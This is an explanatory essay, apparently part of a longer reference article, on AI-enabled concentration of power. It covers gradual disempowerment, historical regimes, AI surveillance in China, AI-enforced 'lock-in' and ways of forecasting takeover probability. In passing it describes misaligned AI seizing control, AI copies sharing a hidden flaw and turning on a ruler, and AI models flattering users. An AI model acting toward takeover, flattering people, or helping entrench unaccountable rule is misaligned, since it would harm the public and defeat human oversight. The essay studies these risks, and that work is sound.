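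Governments' need for taxpayers, workers and soldiers has given them a reason to educate people and extend political rights. AI could reduce this need even in a country where nobody was planning a coup. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to decide which laws to pass and what existing laws meant. If AI also wrote the laws, they could become too complicated for citizens to challenge without its help.

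### Why one institution might not rescue another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can do harm as well as good. A healthy government could repair the economy, or a healthy culture could restrain the government. But for decades, tobacco companies used their profits to shape both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies could likewise use their growing wealth to oppose rules that would protect human jobs.

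Some remedies could also reduce one risk while increasing another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would protect people from poverty. But citizens would depend on the government for money, and the government would no longer need their taxes. Restricting harmful AI-made media would give the government power over what citizens could read and say. Giving voters more power would help restrain the government, but it would make policy more vulnerable to AI that manipulated voters.

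These effects are plausible, but nobody has shown how strong they would be. Norway receives a large income from oil and remains a democracy. It was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that countries with strong institutions could tax AI without losing those institutions. However, Norway still needs its citizens to work and serve in the army, and a fully automated state would not.

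### Legal control and AI advisers

People can hand decisions to AI without losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the systems, and institutions that can change the arrangement. For example, shareholders could still dismiss an AI manager, and voters could still elect a government that promised to restrict AI.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such rights would be enough. AI might work too quickly and on too large a scale for people to oversee, and anyone who took decisions back from it could fall behind competitors who did not. Their argument is strongest for a company acting alone. A law requiring every company to keep people in charge would remove much of the disadvantage within a country, though foreign competitors would still have an incentive to automate.

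Legal ownership would also protect people very unevenly. If shareholders kept real control while everyone else lost their wages and political influence, the shareholders would become a human elite with extreme power, which is a different danger from rule by AI.

AI advisers might help people defend themselves. A trustworthy adviser could explain complicated laws, warn people about manipulation and help them organise. Many people might understand politics better than they do today. This possibility is a serious objection to the idea that humanity would gradually lose power without noticing.

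Good AI advice to individuals may not solve a collective problem. An AI adviser could correctly tell a manager that replacing the staff with AI would save the company, and correctly tell each worker that one person's protest would change nothing. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that society could drift away from human interests even if every AI system did what its user asked. AI advisers would be much more useful if they could negotiate agreements among thousands of people and check that everyone kept them. Their success would depend partly on whether ordinary people had advisers as good as those of large companies and governments.

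Another objection, raised in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that several gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, assume AI would keep improving while people lost influence. Mass unemployment could lead to strikes or strict laws that interrupted the process. That seems quite likely if the disruption came early, while employers and armies still needed people, but less likely if the worst effects came after automation had made strikes ineffective.

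### Concentration or a shift

Hadshar distinguishes power concentration, in which a few actors hold most of the power, from a power shift, in which many actors hold it but none are human. Misaligned takeover and gradual disempowerment could each lead to either outcome, and she has no strong view about which is more likely.

Power could shift to AI systems without producing total control. Thousands of AI-run companies and government agencies might compete with and restrain one another, so that none was beyond challenge. People would still be powerless if none of these systems had to take account of them. But if the systems were all cooperating copies of one model with the same aims, they would be more like a single ruler.

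Hadshar also thinks that whether anyone is deliberately seeking power matters more than how quickly power changes hands. An elected leader might dismantle a democracy on purpose over many years. Extremely persuasive AI might quickly leave most people unable to act in their own interests, even if its makers were only competing for customers.

Forecasters can watch for a plot because it has participants who may be overheard, and usually a moment when they act. In a gradual shift of control to AI, each decision to use AI might be public, legal and sensible for whoever made it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as having no single responsible agent and no single defining event. If control passed this way, a question such as "Will AI have taken over by 2040?" would be hard to settle even in 2040.

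Economic figures could also mislead forecasters. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues use as an illustration, wages rise while AI does part of the work, then collapse before AI can do all of it. A forecaster who took rising wages as a sign that people were keeping their influence would be wrong for most of the time available to act.

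## Whether such control could last

Whoever gained such power, human or AI, would still have to keep it. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, says war, resistance and failed succession have typically brought down totalitarian states. Splits among rulers and changes in their beliefs have also ended regimes. AI might weaken each of these threats, but any of them could still bring down a regime.

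| What has ended or changed concentrated rule | Example | How AI might prevent it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | Stalin's death in 1953 | Medicine extends the ruler's life, or AI keeps following a dead ruler's wishes | Heirs change the AI or disagree about what the ruler wanted |
| Splits in the ruling coalition | Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964 | Loyal AI replaces generals and senior officials | The few remaining rulers turn on each other |
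| Revolt | Strikes and protests toppled the Shah of Iran in 1979 | AI finds organisers early, and machines do the strikers' work | People sabotage machines the regime cannot yet repair without them |
| Defeat or competition from outside | The Allies defeated Nazi Germany in 1945 | The regime becomes stronger than all its rivals | One rival keeps a nuclear deterrent or catches up in AI |
| Change of belief | Soviet leaders lost faith in socialism in the 1980s | AI preserves the regime's original aims | The ruler has a change of heart |

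Removing most of these threats would not make a regime permanent. If each of the five had a 1% chance of ending the regime in any year, it would last about 20 years on average. If AI removed four of them, the regime would last about 100 years on average. To have an even chance of surviving 1,000 years, a regime would have to keep its total risk below about 0.07% a year, including the risk from unforeseen threats.

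### Caplan on succession and outside rivals

*The totalitarian threat*, a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan in a 2008 book on global catastrophes, examines whether totalitarian states could last indefinitely. Totalitarian governments, including those of Stalin, Hitler and Mao, together killed over 100 million civilians. Caplan thinks they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power, and used the rest to try to remake human nature by turning ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants.

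A ruler with an AI workforce would need willing servants much less. Total control could therefore be less violent than Stalin's rule, and so might provoke less resistance.

In a summary on Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Nazi Germany lasted less than 13 years before it was defeated in war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let its people return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

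Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes face a dilemma over succession. To last, a regime needs new leaders as committed as its founders. But while freer countries exist, its future leaders have to learn about them, or the regime will fall dangerously far behind. What they learn may destroy their faith in the system. Caplan concludes that the most dangerous technologies are those that help solve the succession problem, and that the most dangerous political trend is towards world government, which would leave no freer countries to learn about.

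80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* names several technologies that could help such a regime, including better surveillance, longer lives for its leaders, and reliable lie detection. With lie detection, a regime could promote only true believers. If AI carried on a ruler's policies after the ruler's death, the regime might not need a human successor.

A reader of Caplan's post objected that a world government would have no foreign enemy to blame, and so less excuse for taking extraordinary powers. According to a reader quoted in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, Caplan has argued that war helps dictators justify repression at home. The objection has some force if the ruler depends on human soldiers and officials, but much less if the ruler has machines that will act without a justification.

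80,000 Hours also thinks Caplan may be too wary of political union, because closer cooperation could help countries deal with pandemics and other global dangers. The organization is unsure how to weigh that benefit against the risk of tyranny.

### The Soviet Union after Stalin

Soviet history supports Caplan's claim that succession can soften a regime. Within months of Stalin's death in March 1953, his successors released more than a million prisoners. In 1956 Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes to a party congress. But the new leaders had a reason to relax the terror that was unrelated to foreign influence. Stalin had killed many of their colleagues, and they wanted to avoid the same fate.

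Succession did not end the dictatorship, though. The Communist Party ruled for another 38 years, and power passed to a new leader five times.

Foreign comparisons seem to have mattered more in the 1980s. *How the Soviet elite lost faith in socialism in the 1980s* (Popov, 2018) quotes Lenin's claim that socialism would defeat capitalism by making workers more productive. By that standard, the Soviet Union was losing. Some of its leaders had seen the difference for themselves, including Alexander Yakovlev, one of the main architects of Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, who had spent ten years as ambassador to Canada.

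North Korea is a difficult case for Caplan's argument. It has passed power from father to son twice, despite having a much richer and freer country next door. Its current leader, Kim Jong Un, went to school in Switzerland and still kept the system he inherited. Seeing the outside world does not always soften an heir, especially one who could be killed if he lost power.

Caplan attributes much of the Soviet collapse to rulers who lost their nerve, and less of it to revolt. In *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem* (2007), he criticises the economist Ludwig von Mises for believing that dictators must follow public opinion or face overthrow. A later Econlib post points out that there was little sign of resistance in the Baltic republics until Gorbachev let the countries of Eastern Europe go, and suggests that factional conflict within the ruling party would destabilise most totalitarian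 regimes.

The Soviet Union had such a conflict in August 1991. Hardliners detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but officers of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed in three days. Robots loyal to the plotters might have attacked, but if they had been loyal to Gorbachev, the lawful president, they would have stopped the coup at the start and helped him continue his reforms. An obedient AI army strengthens whoever commands it, including a reformer. It can preserve a founder's policies only if it refuses to let later rulers change them.

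### East Germany and the limits of surveillance

East Germany watched its people more closely than almost any other state. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and roughly 180,000 informers in a country of 16.4 million, so about one resident in 60 worked or informed for it. The Stasi cost around 4 billion East German marks a year, or about 240 marks per resident, when the average monthly wage was about 1,300.

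Most of that money paid for people's time. Someone had to open letters, listen to calls and write reports, so the Stasi could closely watch only part of the population. AI could remove this limit at very little cost. Suppose each of those 16.4 million people speaks or writes 20,000 words a day, and an AI model can read a million words for 20 cents. Reading everything would cost about $24 million a year, or $1.50 per person. The regime would still have to pay for microphones, phone taps and storage, but modern phones and computers already record much of what people say and do.

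Better surveillance probably would not have saved East Germany. The Stasi reported widespread discontent, but Erich Honecker, the country's leader, later said he had largely ignored the reports because the Western press contained the same information. On 31 August 1989, ten weeks before the Berlin Wall opened, the head of the Stasi asked his regional commanders whether an uprising like the one in 1953 was coming, and one of them assured him that it was not.

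Soviet tanks crushed the 1953 uprising in East Germany, but in 1989 Gorbachev kept his troops in their barracks. Hungary had opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left that way. When about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October, thousands of police and soldiers were waiting, but local officials received no clear order to attack and pulled them back. Nine days later, the colleagues of Erich Honecker, the East German leader, forced him out.

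The Chinese government had faced huge protests a few months earlier. It sent in the army, which killed hundreds of people, possibly many more, and the Communist Party still rules China. The contrast supports Caplan's view that a regime's willingness to use force can matter more than what it knows about its opponents.

AI could have helped Honecker most by replacing the reluctant forces in Leipzig, but someone would still have had to order the attack. East Germany is a weak test of total control because it depended on a foreign protector and its people could flee across foreign borders. Neither would be true under a ruler who dominated the whole world.

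### Evidence on AI and repression in China

China provides the best evidence so far on whether AI can strengthen an existing regime. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats there between 2014 and 2020. It combines these with almost three million government purchasing contracts and a list of 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition AI to identify which local security agencies bought the technology and when.

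Local unrest led security agencies to buy more facial-recognition AI and high-resolution cameras. When unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below a province, rose by one standard deviation, its agencies' purchases of facial-recognition AI rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. AI had apparently begun to replace some of the people who enforce the government's orders.

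It is harder to tell whether the AI reduced unrest, because the places that bought the most of it also had the most unrest. To address this, Beraja and colleagues first worked out which weather conditions made unrest more likely on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. Thunder, rain and visibility were among the most useful predictors. They then compared prefectures with similar weather but different amounts of AI.

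Such weather increased unrest by about a quarter less in prefectures with one standard deviation more security AI. The reduction was at least half in prefectures with both more AI and more cameras. Cameras alone had no clear effect. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, also had no clear effect, which makes it less likely that the result is simply due to well-run local governments buying more technology and having fewer protests.

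The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to about half. Unlike the weather, the AI purchases were not random, so another policy that agencies introduced along with the AI could explain some of the result. Beraja and colleagues checked several possibilities, including police hiring, earlier unrest and officials' hopes of promotion, and none explained it.

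They also found that repression helped the AI industry. Companies that won a security contract after local unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49%, and many of these were for commercial customers. The companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. A government that buys AI to control its people could therefore strengthen its AI industry, which would then supply it with better tools.

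None of this comes close to showing that AI can make a regime permanent. Beraja and colleagues do not think China's political stability rests mainly on AI. Their data cover mostly local unrest, and national crises may work differently. In November 2022, protests against Covid restrictions spread to many Chinese cities despite the cameras, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. But the police later traced some of the protesters, which may discourage people from joining future protests.

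The data also end before large language models became common. These models could do much of the reading and listening that Stasi officers once did. In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts that had used its models to work on a tool for monitoring social media, apparently to tell Chinese authorities about protests in Western countries. This is evidence of demand for such tools, but little evidence of how well they work. 80,000 Hours quotes Toby Ord's observation that the internet and encrypted messages have also given opponents new ways to organise.

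### Preserving a ruler's aims

Even a regime that suppressed all its opponents could change its own aims, as the Soviet Union did. Holden Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. But in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he listed this idea among the weakest parts of his argument that this could be the most important century in history, and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

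*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues in much more detail that advanced AI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue almost any set of aims for millions of years, and perhaps far longer. It does not argue that anyone is likely to do this.

The institution would first need a lasting record of what its founders wanted. Written constitutions are unreliable records because words change meaning and later judges interpret them in new ways. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose that the founders instead leave behind AI systems that understand their aims, or detailed digital copies of their own brains. Later generations could consult these about situations the founders had never imagined.

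This would work only if the stored system had the founders' aims. Nobody can yet confirm that about an AI system, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's methods shows, and nobody can copy a human brain in enough detail. Founders who disagreed would also have to settle their differences before making the record.

The institution would then have to protect the record from damage. Digital storage makes this much easier, because a computer can compare several copies and restore any part that differs from the majority. If each of five copies has an independent 1% chance of damage to a particular part between checks, the majority will be wrong about once in 100,000 checks. With 11 copies, it will be wrong about once in two billion.

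The copies must fail independently for this to work, so the institution would have to keep them in different places and on different kinds of equipment. A virus that reached every copy could defeat the scheme. Error correction would also preserve any mistake in the original.

Finally, AI systems would have to carry out the founders' wishes. They would run the police, the armed forces and the administration, and defend the institution against anyone who tried to change it. Systems that keep learning might gradually acquire different aims, so the institution could restart them from their original state or have unchanged copies review their decisions. Restarting them would erase some of what they had learned.

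Enforcement has the most demanding conditions. The AI systems must be reliable, able to maintain their own power stations and factories, and strong enough to defeat every opponent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up the institution, or that one group already dominates. They therefore explain how someone could keep total control, without showing that it would be any easier to gain.

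Rulers would also have to decide whether anyone could change the AI's aims later. If their heirs could, a reformer like Gorbachev might undo the system of control. Fixing the aims permanently would prevent this, but the rulers themselves would then be unable to correct a mistake or adopt a better idea. Many would probably hesitate to give up that much freedom, though a ruler who was dying or feared his colleagues might be willing to.

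If it became possible to create digital people, minds that live inside computers, a regime could control them even more tightly. 80,000 Hours suggests that a regime losing control of them could reset their world to a point before that began.

### What could still break a lock-in

Dictators often make terrible decisions because their subordinates are afraid to give them bad news. In China in the late 1950s, local officials greatly exaggerated the grain harvest, so the government took too much grain from the countryside, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. AI could measure the crops from satellite images, without relying on officials who have careers to protect. But AI models tend to flatter their users, and people who know that a machine records everything they say will hide what they think. AI would therefore give a ruler much better information about harvests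 than about public opinion.

Bad information alone would probably not end total control. Mao remained in power after the famine because nobody was strong enough to remove him. A ruler who no longer needed the population's cooperation could survive even worse mistakes, as long as those mistakes did not damage the AI systems or the industries that supported them.

The AI systems could also come into conflict with each other. Human officers stage coups partly because they want power for themselves. Copies of a single model with the same aims would have much less reason to fight, and the institution could restart any copy that began to behave differently. These safeguards would work well if the model's developers had solved the alignment problem. If they had not, every copy might have the same hidden flaw, and all of them might turn against the ruler at once. A ruler who used several different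 models to guard against this would make conflict among them possible again.

New inventions might upset a regime in unforeseeable ways. 80,000 Hours notes that the printing press helped shift power from the church to city merchants. A world ruler could ban dangerous research or let only trusted AI systems do it. A regime with foreign rivals could not safely do this, because they could take advantage of its slower progress. But even a world ruler would have to guess which research was dangerous, and a harmless-looking discovery might help the regime's opponents. This objection to lasting control therefore remains largely unanswered, at least until few important technologies are left to discover.

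Distance could weaken control if people settled other star systems. The nearest is just over four light years away, so a ruler on Earth would wait more than eight years for a reply to a message. A colony could rebel and build up its defences before the ruler found out. But the ruler could send copies of the enforcing AI with the settlers, or forbid them to leave. Distance would matter much less within the solar system, where messages take hours at most.

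Distance alone would not free the colonies if the copies kept their original aims. But if the copies changed, Earth might not find out until a colony was strong enough to resist, and the regime would then have an outside rival again.

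## How the probability has been estimated

Several people have estimated the chance that AI will let a small group take over a country or the world. Their answers range from about 10% to more than 50%, largely because they were answering different questions. None could count past cases, because nobody has ever had total control.

### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can divide the path to total control into steps, estimate the chance of each, and multiply. For the four steps of a domination scenario,

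P(total control) = P(lead) × P(superiority) × P(independence) × P(entrenchment)

where independence means no longer needing people who could refuse, and each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. If every step has a 50% chance, the total is about 6%. At 70% each it is 24%, and at 80% it is 41%. Modest disagreements about the steps therefore become large disagreements about the outcome.

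The method is useful for showing how a person's estimate for one step limits their estimate of the total. Someone who thinks a leader would have only a 5% chance of overcoming its rivals' nuclear weapons cannot put the total probability above 5%, however likely the other steps seem.

Multiplying the average probabilities of several steps can give the wrong answer when one cause affects them all. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a fast intelligence explosion, and each of four steps has an 80% chance if the explosion happens and a 20% chance if AI progress stays slow. Each step then has a 50% chance on average, and multiplying the four averages gives 6%. But the chance that all four steps happen is 41% with an explosion and 0.16% with slow progress, so the correct answer is the average of those two figures, about 21%.

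The careless forecaster ignored that success at one step makes the next more likely. If somebody has gained a large lead, a fast explosion has probably happened, so the probability of the second step should be 68%, not 50%. By the same reasoning, the third should be about 76% and the fourth about 79%, which brings the combined probability back to 21%.

A longer list of steps also tends to produce a lower overall probability, because people often assign a fairly high probability to any single step. Someone who gives 80% to each of eight steps gets 17%, even if the eight are just the original four, each split in two.

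Each chain also covers only one route to total control. If there were five independent routes, each with a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 23%. A person can therefore think each route improbable and still consider the overall danger serious.

### An estimate of 23%

In November 2026, nonplus estimated in Forethought's newsletter about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

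Most of this risk, including its two largest routes, involves heads of government. In one of those routes, an autocracy outpaces its democratic rivals in AI, and in the other, an elected leader joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes led by the head of an AI company have a combined probability of about 8%, roughly a third of the total. Nonplus gives them a lower figure mainly because a company's home government could notice its rise and block it.

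The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports that reasoning. But if automated research let a company pull far ahead within a few months, officials might find out too late to stop it.

The autocracy route needs much more than a lead in AI. Suppose, for illustration, that an autocracy has a 30% chance of overtaking the democracies, then a 40% chance of dominating them despite their nuclear weapons, and then a 50% chance of ending up under the control of fewer than 25 people. The route would have a 6% chance overall. Someone who thinks the first figure is too high because China is short of advanced chips, or the second is too high because of nuclear deterrence, would lower the total.

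Nonplus combines overall gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and gives wide ranges around the results. A model like this makes the reasoning easier to follow and can expose contradictions in it, but it adds no new evidence. Agreement between the model and the overall gut estimate is only weak confirmation, because the same person supplied both.

### Starting from history

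Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a group of past cases that resemble the one in question. Coups are a fairly good reference class, since more than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010. For an event that has never happened, one common approach is a formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace:

chance of success next time = (past successes + 1) ÷ (past cases + 2)

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a case. Nobody has conquered the world in the five centuries since European ships first reached both the Americas and India, which gives a probability of one in seven (14%) for the next century. Going back about fifty centuries, to the first states, gives one in 52 (2%). Neither Britain's industrial lead nor the American nuclear monopoly led to world domination, and counting only those two cases gives one in four for the next such lead.

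None of these counts is clearly the right one. For most of the fifty centuries, world conquest was impossible because nobody could reach the whole world. Rulers have also always depended on human soldiers and workers, and AI might change that. History is a better starting point for estimating the chance of a takeover in a single country.

In Cognitive Revolution's July 2025 interview *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Tom Davidson guessed that the United States has about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years. Based on existing political trends alone, without the effect of AI, he would have said around 2%. He means roughly the kind of coup he described to 80,000 Hours, in which a tiny group or even one person uses AI to seize power over a whole country.

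Davidson gave two main reasons for the higher figure. He expected AI to improve quickly, and he thought the United States was doing a poor job of limiting both its AI companies and its president. The second reason is a judgement about American politics in mid-2025, so the estimate may not apply to other countries.

Davidson declined to give a number for the next five years, though he thought there was some risk. In the fastest case he described, AI companies automate their research within three years, a few people control superintelligence after four, and the power grab comes a year later. If the 10% were spread evenly over 30 years, the first five would account for 1.7 percentage points. But his reasoning implies that the risk depends on when AI becomes capable enough, so an even spread is probably wrong.

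### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

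The experts considered 24 risks, and each rated only the ones they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. On average, they gave "power centralization" an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as before, and an 11% chance if governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. One panellist thought this danger would be especially persistent because "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits".

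Power centralization ranked fourth by average severity, but the ranking means little because it scored 3.47 out of 5 and the top three risks all scored 3.49. When all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% included power centralization. Only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher, at 26.8%.

The 18% figure covers more than the chance of total control by 2030. Saeri and colleagues defined the risk as a concentration of power and resources that leads to unfair distribution of benefits and greater inequality. Harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. $100 billion is about a thousandth of what the world produces each year, so AI could cause losses above that threshold without giving anybody political control. The catastrophic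 level also included "authoritarian lock-in", which some experts may have had in mind.

The average may also hide a wide split among experts. If 80 out of 100 experts said 5% and the other 20 said 70%, the average would be 18%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were, and that power centralization was among the risks with more disagreement because there is no historical record on which to base estimates.

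Their 95% confidence interval, 12% to 25%, reflects how much the average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts. It doesn't reflect how far experts as a group might be from the truth, and they could well be too pessimistic. Only 20% of the 826 people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey, and other participants volunteered. People already worried about AI may have been more willing to take part. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do.

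### Tournaments, panels and markets

In a forecasting tournament, organisers score people's predictions against what happens, so they can learn whose judgement to trust. This works well for questions that have answers within a few years. For events later in the century, organisers can only ask people who did well on short-term questions and hope that their skill carries over.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the specialists' median estimate, which Saeri and colleagues cite, was roughly a 3% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century. The tournament's superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions, gave about 0.4%.

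The superforecasters predicted AI progress less accurately than the specialists did, which weakens the case for preferring their answer because of their general record. They expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the specialists expected it in 2030, but it happened in July 2025. This does not show that the specialists are right about extinction, because forecasting what AI can do is different from forecasting what people will do with it. Neither group's figure is an estimate of the chance of total control, because people could survive total control.

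A panel can also forecast one step of a domination scenario. *USG Role in Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop on the US government's possible role in building the first "AIR-10", the workshop's name for a milestone in advanced AI. Assuming that AIR-10 was first built in the United States by 2035, participants gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would build it. Subject specialists gave 40% on average and forecasters 28%. Participants were very unsure, with an average 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%.

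The most likely version was a government-led consortium, at 14%, followed by a single private contractor, at 9%. If the government led the project, participants gave a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control it. Multiplying this by the 34% chance that the government leads the project gives about a 16% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control the first such AI.

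That is not a forecast of domination, because legislators and courts might supervise the project well. But it is relevant to nonplus's routes, because a president who commanded a military project might not need to team up with a company. On the panel's figures, private companies without government leadership remain the most likely developers, so their executives' attitude would still matter a great deal.

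Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, are poorly suited to total control. Suppose a contract's price implied a 23% chance of total control by 2100. Someone certain it would not happen could buy the opposite contract for 77 cents and collect a dollar in 2100. That is a return of about 0.35% a year, less than many savings accounts pay, so the person would have little reason to correct the price. If total control did happen, the new ruler might not let the people who bet on it collect their winnings. Markets are more useful for events that could happen within a year or two, such as a government passing a particular law.

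### Scenarios and war games

A scenario describes one possible course of events in detail. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) follows a fictional American company as AI takes over its research. In one ending, misaligned AI seizes control, and in the other, a small committee ends up in charge of superintelligence. Writing a scenario forces forecasters to decide who does what and when, so they may notice a step that doesn't make sense, but it doesn't show how likely the scenario is.

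Details can make a story seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would break off. The second group gave a higher probability, even though relations could also break off without an invasion. Readers of a vivid scenario about a coup could easily make the same mistake.

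In a war game, people play the parts of governments, companies or armies and respond to each other's moves. This is useful for studying domination because the outcome depends so much on what rivals would do, and a player may try something the organisers never considered. But a coup that succeeds in three games out of ten does not necessarily have a 30% chance of succeeding in reality, because the organisers choose the rules and the players do not risk their lives or careers.

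Organisers can also ignore a result they dislike. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese officers rehearsed their plan in a war game, and an umpire ruled that American bombers had sunk two Japanese aircraft carriers. An admiral overruled him, and Japan went on to lose four carriers in the battle.

Computer simulations raise a similar issue, because their results follow from their assumptions. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, a post on LessWrong, uses a simulation to argue that AI could displace workers faster than public awareness, legislation and democratic pressure could respond. In the simulation's main case, the time to prevent this runs out around 2027. The author puts the probability that society is heading for stable autocracy by default above 50%, but also expects the post to be wrong in specific ways. The 2027 date would be hard to check even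 afterwards, because nobody can observe when prevention becomes impossible.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, is more worried about AI itself taking control. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, he said he expects an AI takeover and human extinction by default. He puts the odds of a better future at roughly 25–30%. In that future, countries coordinate, check each other's AI hardware, and choose the values of superintelligent AI through democratic processes.

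### Why the figures cannot be averaged

These forecasts concern different events, places and periods.

| Source | What the forecast is about | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people control humanity's future, if superintelligence arrives this century and alignment is solved | 23% |
| Davidson, in Cognitive Revolution | An AI-enabled coup in the United States within 30 years of 2025 | 10% |
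| Saeri and colleagues | Power centralization causes catastrophic harm by 2030, without new mitigation | 18% |
| *USG Role in Advanced AI Development* | A US government-led project builds the first AIR-10, if it appears in the United States by 2035 | 34% |
| *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* | Stable autocracy is the default result of current trends | over 50% |
| Kokotajlo, in the interview with Rodriguez | Humanity achieves a coordinated and democratic transition | 25–30% |

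Nonplus's figure is more than twice Davidson's, but it is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and alignment succeeding. It contributes about 12 percentage points to the overall probability if the chance of both is 50%, and about 5 if the chance is 20%. The overall probability would also include any cases in which a small group took control with less advanced AI.

Davidson's figure has no such conditions, but a coup in the United States is a much smaller event than control of the world. If the plotters then had a 30% chance of dominating all other countries, a 10% chance of a coup would mean a 3% chance of world domination by that route within 30 years. The headline figures therefore don't show which of the two is more pessimistic.

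Kokotajlo's estimate could also be consistent with nonplus's. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence is certain to arrive this century but alignment has a 40% chance of success. Applying nonplus's 23% to that 40% would give about a 9% chance of rule by a tiny group. That would leave a 60% chance of failed alignment, which includes AI takeover, and a 31% chance of other outcomes.

Even two estimates of "catastrophe" may refer to very different events. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments gave probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. One of those tournaments set the threshold at about 800 million deaths, whereas the Delphi study set it at one million deaths or a large enough loss of another kind. That difference could explain much of the apparent disagreement.

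### Reasons to distrust the estimates

Some bad outcomes fall outside these questions. Nonplus assumes that alignment succeeds, which rules out a takeover by misaligned AI. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe might involve neither a coup nor a ruling group of 25 people. Nonplus would also not count rule by a few thousand members of a party or a wealthy elite, although everyone else might be just as powerless.

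Other outcomes are hard to classify. 80,000 Hours' interview with Rose Hadshar describes a few oligarchs making the important decisions while elections continue. Some forecasters would call that control by a small group, others an unusually corrupt democracy. *New 80k problem profile* points out that it may also be unclear whether humans or AI systems are behind a takeover. Two people who agree completely about what will happen could therefore still give different probabilities.

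The forecasters are also closely connected. 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people, at a handful of organisations, working to reduce the risk of AI-enabled power concentration. Davidson and Hadshar both work at Forethought, which published nonplus's estimate. The forecasters read each other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.

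Averaging their forecasts would help less than one might expect. If 25 equally skilled forecasters had errors with a correlation of 0.5, their average would be only about as accurate as the average of two forecasters with independent errors. The published figures are also probably too high, because people who find total control far-fetched are unlikely to spend weeks estimating its probability. Someone who expects slow adoption to give institutions time to respond, as Kapoor and colleagues do, might give several of the steps much lower probabilities.

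Nobody has a record of forecasting total control accurately, and waiting will do little to settle whose estimate was right. Suppose one person gives it a 5% chance, another gives it 23%, and it never happens. The first gave that outcome a probability of 95% and the second 77%, so it would favour the first by only about 1.2 to 1. The American forecasts of the Soviet bomb, which missed by almost four years, also give little reason for confidence.

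### How the numbers can still help

Officials and companies have to decide how much to spend on preventing total control. If they refuse to estimate its probability, they will still act as if it were high or low, but nobody will be able to examine their assumptions.

Some decisions do not require a precise estimate. Suppose a set of audits would reduce the risk of total control by a tenth. If the risk is 23%, the audits have about a one in 43 chance of preventing it. If the risk is 2%, they have a one in 500 chance. Even the lower figure could justify fairly cheap audits, since the harm might be permanent. Stopping AI development for decades would cost far more, so that decision would depend heavily on which estimate was closer to the truth. Saeri and colleagues say many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable.

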